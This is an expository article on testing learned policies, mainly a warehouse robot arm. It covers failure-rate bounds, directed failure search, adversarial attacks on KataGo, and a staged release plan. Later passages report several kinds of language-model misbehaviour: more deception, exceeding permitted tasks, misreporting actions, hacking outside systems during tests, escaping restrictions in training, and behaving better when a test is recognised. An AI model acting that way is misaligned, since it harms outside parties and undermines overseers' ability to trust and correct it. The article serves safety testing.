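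A more serious reason is that a reassuring map can lead a developer to skip a better test. Suppose that 20 of 100 policies have a dangerous fault, and that tests with altered scenes would catch 16 of them. If heat maps exposed one more, three faulty policies would reach the warehouse instead of four. But suppose the maps look worrying for only five of the 20, and the developer skips the altered scenes whenever a map looks fine. At least 15 faulty policies would then reach the warehouse, which is at least 11 more than if the developer had ignored the maps and tested every policy.

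A check that takes little effort and sometimes finds a fault is therefore worth running, as long as engineers may use it to add tests but never to remove them. The underpass team's map of the curb, for example, was a good reason to collect training images without puddles. The team would still have needed to test the network at night, even if a map of a pedestrian had shown the heat in the right place.

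Developers should use maps more sparingly in the safety case, where an assessor may take a convincing picture as evidence that the policy is safe. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who retrained networks to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Because this can be done while barely changing the outputs, a developer's own map is not independent evidence. An assessor who wants to use heat maps should generate them from the exact version of the policy that will be deployed, on images the developer did not choose.

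## Behavioural tests before deployment

A behavioural test runs the policy in chosen conditions and measures what it does. Unlike a heat map, it can give developers a failure rate to compare with a safety limit, but showing that a policy meets a low limit takes more runs than many people expect. Suppose the warehouse arm stops for a dummy hand in 1,000 trials in a row. A policy that fails on average once in 500 trials would still stop all 1,000 times about one time in seven.

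### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table assumes that the developer can test one reach-in a minute, day and night.

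| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Under 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | Nearly 6 years |

If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs. If the developer retrains the policy to fix the fault, the count of runs restarts at zero, because the retrained network is a different policy.

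Even a low failure rate can mean frequent failures. At a site where workers reach into the bin 200 times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per reach means one failure every 50 days on average, or one every 2.5 days across 20 such sites.

The bound also holds only for the conditions the runs sampled. If every dummy hand wears an orange glove, 3,000 clean runs bound the failure rate for gloved hands at 0.1% but don't limit the rate for bare hands. If 2% of reach-ins at a new site were bare-handed and the policy never stopped for a bare hand, the arm would fail in at least 2% of reach-ins, 20 times the bound. Similarly, a thousand runs with the same hand in the same place test little more than that one scene.

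If the developer copied the site's mix of conditions, 30,000 runs would include only 600 with bare hands, enough to bound the failure rate in that condition at 0.5%. It is usually better to test rare and dangerous conditions more often than they occur at the site.

### Searching for rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how easily random testing can miss a catastrophic failure. They trained simulated humanoids to stand and counted any fall as a catastrophe. Of the five agents they tested, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent was trained on.

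Their alternative starts from the fact that an agent fails more often early in training. They trained a second network on records from that period to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's pose. They then searched for failures in four steps:

1. Draw many random starting conditions. This is cheap because nobody has to run the agent on them.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
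3. Run the finished agent from there.
4. Repeat with a new draw until the agent fails.

They also tried this on a simulated car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure. (The last column is the median saving per agent, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two.)

| Task | Failure | Random testing | Directed search | Saving |
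|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | Falling | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, also beat random testing in most cases. But it found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. An agent can also learn to handle those starting conditions and still have the underlying fault.

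Directed search picks hard cases on purpose, so its raw failure rate is too high for ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each run a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\, c_t \qquad w_t = \frac{\text{probability of these conditions in use}}{\text{probability of these conditions in the test}}$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the arm is holding a heavy parcel in 1% of real reach-ins, and the developer gives it one in half of 1,000 test runs. Each heavy run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the arm fails to stop in ten heavy runs and no others, the raw failure rate is 1%, but the estimate for ordinary use is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02%. The true rate could be higher, because seeing no failures in the 500 runs without a heavy parcel only shows that the failure rate for such runs is probably below 0.6%.

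Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 weighted episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 random ones. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, which left no basis for choosing among them. Their method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

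Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor doesn't help if the finished agent fails in different ways from the weaker agents. The search also covers only the range of conditions used in training. If every hand on the warehouse test rig wore an orange glove, the predictor would have no data on bare hands and the search would never include one.

### Generating scenes the agent has not encountered

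In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generated new scenes to look for weaknesses. They recorded 10,000 frames from an agent and trained a network to compress and reconstruct them. They could then adjust the compressed version of a frame to produce new frames that pushed the agent's outputs towards a chosen target, such as a low predicted return even for the best action.

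Researchers used generated frames to test a Seaquest agent and came to suspect that it had not learned to surface for air. They chose an action and generated frames in which the agent placed a high value on it. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed almost no oxygen left, when the only sensible action is to go up. Ordinary games then confirmed that the agent mostly died by suffocation.

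A driving agent had a more dangerous fault. It seemed not to have learned that hitting people was bad. The researchers had trained it in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated frames for which the agent predicted a low return. These frames contained cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person.

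The generated frames were inconclusive because the generator had also been trained on scenes with careful pedestrians and might rarely draw a person in front of the car. The researchers therefore tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran people over, though they don't report how often.

Their generator also used saliency without anyone having to interpret a map. An ordinary generator tends to leave out the ball in Pong because it covers so few pixels. When the researchers used guided backpropagation to give salient pixels more weight, the agent's score when playing from redrawn frames rose from −8 to 4. It reached 14, the same as with real frames, when they also trained the generator to draw frames that produced the same outputs from the agent as the real ones. The saliency may have helped simply by tracing small objects, which guided backpropagation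 does even in a network with random weights. On another game, Q*bert, the agent scored 31 with redrawn frames and 64 with real ones, so generated scenes can still lack something important.

Rupprecht and colleagues point out that a saliency map needs an existing input. A team with no image of a distracted pedestrian, for example, cannot produce a saliency map for that case.

### Opponents that search for a weakness

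In a game, a learned opponent can search for a policy's weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could query on any position.

The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. They added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack against the repaired program, they found a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, at a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. The same adversary lost to human amateurs.

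For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. People had played against KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the fault. Those games were a large behavioural test, but the opponents were ordinary players, who don't play in the way that exposes the fault.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The table shows how many search steps KataGo or its replacement used to look ahead before each move. More search makes a program stronger and usually harder to exploit.

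| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | Never lost to the original ring adversary | Lost 91% of games to a new trick (512 steps), and a later version lost 56% to a new ring attack (65,536 steps) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% (512 steps) to one ring adversary and 42% (65,536 steps) to another |
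| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | Lost 2.5% to the original ring adversary (512 steps) | Lost 78% to a retrained version of it (65,536 steps) |

The attacks behind the 91% and 81% results each took about 6% or less of the computing power used to train the program under attack. The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096.

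*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the ring adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. The results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence like this also needs testing against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

These win rates don't predict how often a robot arm would fail in a warehouse, because workers won't spend weeks learning to defeat it. They do show why a developer needs new tests after a repair. If the arm fails to stop for a bare hand and the developer adds images of that hand to the training data, passing the same test again is weak evidence that the repair worked. The developer should test the arm with hands that weren't in the training data, then search for failures again.

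### Tests in a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of dangerous tests without risk to anyone. Chen and colleagues' robot benchmark uses 13,200 disturbed episodes per model, which would take about nine days at one physical run a minute. That is an average of only 600 episodes for each of the 22 disturbances, and even if all 600 succeeded, they would bound the failure rate under that disturbance at 0.5%.

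A bound from simulated runs applies only to the simulated robot. To check whether it is also useful for the real one, the developer can repeat a few hundred scenes on the physical arm. If the real arm takes longer to brake with a heavy parcel and hits the dummy hand in scenes where the simulated arm stopped in time, the developer should correct the simulator and repeat the simulated runs before counting them towards the bound. Close agreement would support using the simulator for similar scenes, but not for objects missing from the simulator. The failure to cover such objects was the main weakness in the safety case for the SMIRK braking system.

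### Release decisions for language-model agents

Companies also use behavioural tests to decide whether to release language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and operating software. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse in two safety evaluations but does not name them.

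Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent at completing tasks. A test that measured only task success might therefore have favoured it. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, so a tester would need an independent record of its actions.

Someone also has to read those records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 in which models attacked outside systems, some during tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A test can cause real harm if the system under test can reach the outside world, so the warehouse developer has good reason to use a dummy hand.

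On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. The delay was a precaution, whereas OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra followed a failed test.

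### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and a model that does so may behave differently from how it would in real use. Let $p$ be the failure rate in real use, and let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and behaves well because of it. If it otherwise behaves as it would in real use, the tests will show a failure rate of

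$$(1-q)\,p$$

If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 90%, the tests show a failure rate of 0.1%. If $q$ is 100%, they show no failures however many runs the developer carries out, and the bound of $3/n$ does not apply to real use.

A robot policy can have the same problem even if it has no concept of a test. Suppose the test rig has yellow tape on the floor and the customer's warehouse does not. A policy could learn to stop for hands only when the tape is in view. It would pass every test on the rig and fail at the customer's site. For a robot, the remedy is fairly simple, because the developer can run some tests at the site during ordinary work. Making a test realistic enough to fool a capable language model is harder, and knowing whether the model was fooled is harder still.

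That is a reason to study the inside of a network as well as its behaviour. Researchers can look for activations that differ between tests and real use, suppress them, and see whether the model behaves worse. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison to study KataGo's fault, using two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The researchers already knew from the adversary which positions to examine, and they describe the comparison as a starting point for further work.

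Suppressing activations is not conclusive either. When researchers removed the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent, it could still detect some buzzsaws by other means. A model could similarly have several ways to recognise a test, so editing one might not change its behaviour.

A heat map can't replace this kind of analysis. If a policy on the rig stops for hands only near yellow tape, its heat map could still highlight the hand, as a sound policy's would. A cue such as the lighting has no single location to highlight. For a language model, the equivalent map would highlight words in a prompt, but a highlighted word could matter for the task, for recognising the test or for both.

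### A test plan for the warehouse robot

The developer of the warehouse arm could combine these methods as follows. The numerical limits are examples, because real ones would depend on the site and the applicable safety rules.

| Step | What the developer does | What holds up the release | Where a heat map could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Lists what the arm must not do, with a limit for each | A hazard without a limit | Nowhere |
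| Altered states | Changes one thing in the bin at a time | The arm moves with a hand in the bin | Heat on an unexpected object adds it to the list |
| Shifted environments | Changes the camera position, lighting, packaging, parcel weight and command delay | The arm stops late or not at all | Heat on the background suggests what to change |
| Directed search | Looks for failures in a simulator, then repeats them on the real arm | The real arm fails too | A map of the failed scene may suggest a cause |
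| Training seeds | Trains five policies and gives each the same tests | The policies stop for different things | A difference between their maps suggests a scene to try |
| Failure bound | Runs 30,000 new reach-ins with the chosen policy | Any failure | Nowhere |
| Fallback | Tests a separate device that stops the arm | The device fails, or fails together with the policy | Nowhere |
| Staged release | Increases speed and the number of sites gradually | A failure at the current stage | Nowhere |
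| Monitoring | Records every time the fallback had to act | A failure rate above the limit | A map of the recorded frame suggests the next test |

The main hazard is that the arm moves while a hand is in the bin. The developer might require the arm to be still within 0.3 seconds of a hand entering, with at most one failure in every 10,000 entries. A second limit should cover how often the arm stops when nobody is there. Without it, an arm that never moved would pass, and workers might switch off the safeguards on an arm that stopped constantly.

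The altered states should include a bare hand, an orange parcel with no hand near it, a hand partly hidden by a parcel, and hands entering from each side. The developer should run these tests whatever the heat maps highlight. If a map also highlights the parcel counter in the corner of the image, the developer should add a run in which the counter resets. Conditions can interact, so the developer should also test them in pairs. Six conditions with three settings each make 729 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen scenes can cover every pair of settings.

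Training several policies with different seeds shows whether the training is reliable. If four of five policies stop for bare hands and the other stops only for orange gloves, whether a policy stops for bare hands depends on the seed as well as the training data. The developer could deploy one of the four, but it would be better to add examples of bare hands to the data, train again and repeat the tests.

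The 30,000 reach-ins for the failure bound should use scenes that were not used to train or choose the policy. Otherwise a clean record may be partly luck. If five policies each fail once in 1,000 reach-ins, the chance that at least one completes 1,000 runs without a failure is about 90%. Four test rigs, each running one reach-in a minute, would complete all 30,000 in a little over five days. The developer could divide the runs equally among ten kinds of hand and sleeve, and the 3,000 runs for each kind would bound its failure rate at 0.1%. The overall bound of 1 in 10,000 would then apply only to a site with the same mix of hands and sleeves.

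For the fallback, the developer could fit a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the side of the bin where workers stand. When something breaks a beam, the curtain stops the motors without involving the policy. This makes a much lower injury rate possible to demonstrate. Testing directly for a rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million reach-ins, or 57 years at one a minute. But 30,000 clean runs of the policy and 3,000 of the curtain give bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

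That multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. A worker who reaches in from an unexpected side might be outside the view of both the camera and the curtain, so the developer also has to test the complete system. Stopping can also be unsafe. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, it must let that person push it away.

The release itself could have four stages:

1. The policy receives live images and chooses commands, but the existing system controls the arm. This is safe, but it can't show what would follow from the policy's own movements.
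2. The policy controls the arm at reduced speed at one site, with trained staff.
3. The arm runs at full speed at the same site.
4. The developer adds other sites, after repeating the altered-state tests at each one.

Each stage limits how much harm an undetected fault can do. One site with 200 reach-ins a day has about 6,000 in a month. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer should expect at most 0.6 policy failures in that time, and the curtain should catch nearly all of them. Similarly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI in research on future models.

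Monitoring can also use the light curtain. Whenever a hand breaks a beam and the policy does not choose to stop in time, the system records a policy failure, even though nobody was hurt. If 6,000 reach-ins occur without a failure, the policy's failure rate at that site is probably below 0.05%. The monitor should not rely on the policy's own confidence, because KataGo remained confident until it was about to lose.

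An alarm also needs a fast response. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 another OpenAI model, still in training, got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. A robot arm can injure someone in less than a second, so its monitor must be able to stop it without waiting for a person.

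After any recorded failure, the site should return to the previous system while the developer investigates. A heat map of the recorded frame may help the developer choose what to change in the scene first, such as a shiny parcel beside the hand. The developer then recreates the scene with and without that parcel, retrains the policy if necessary, and restarts the count of clean runs from zero.
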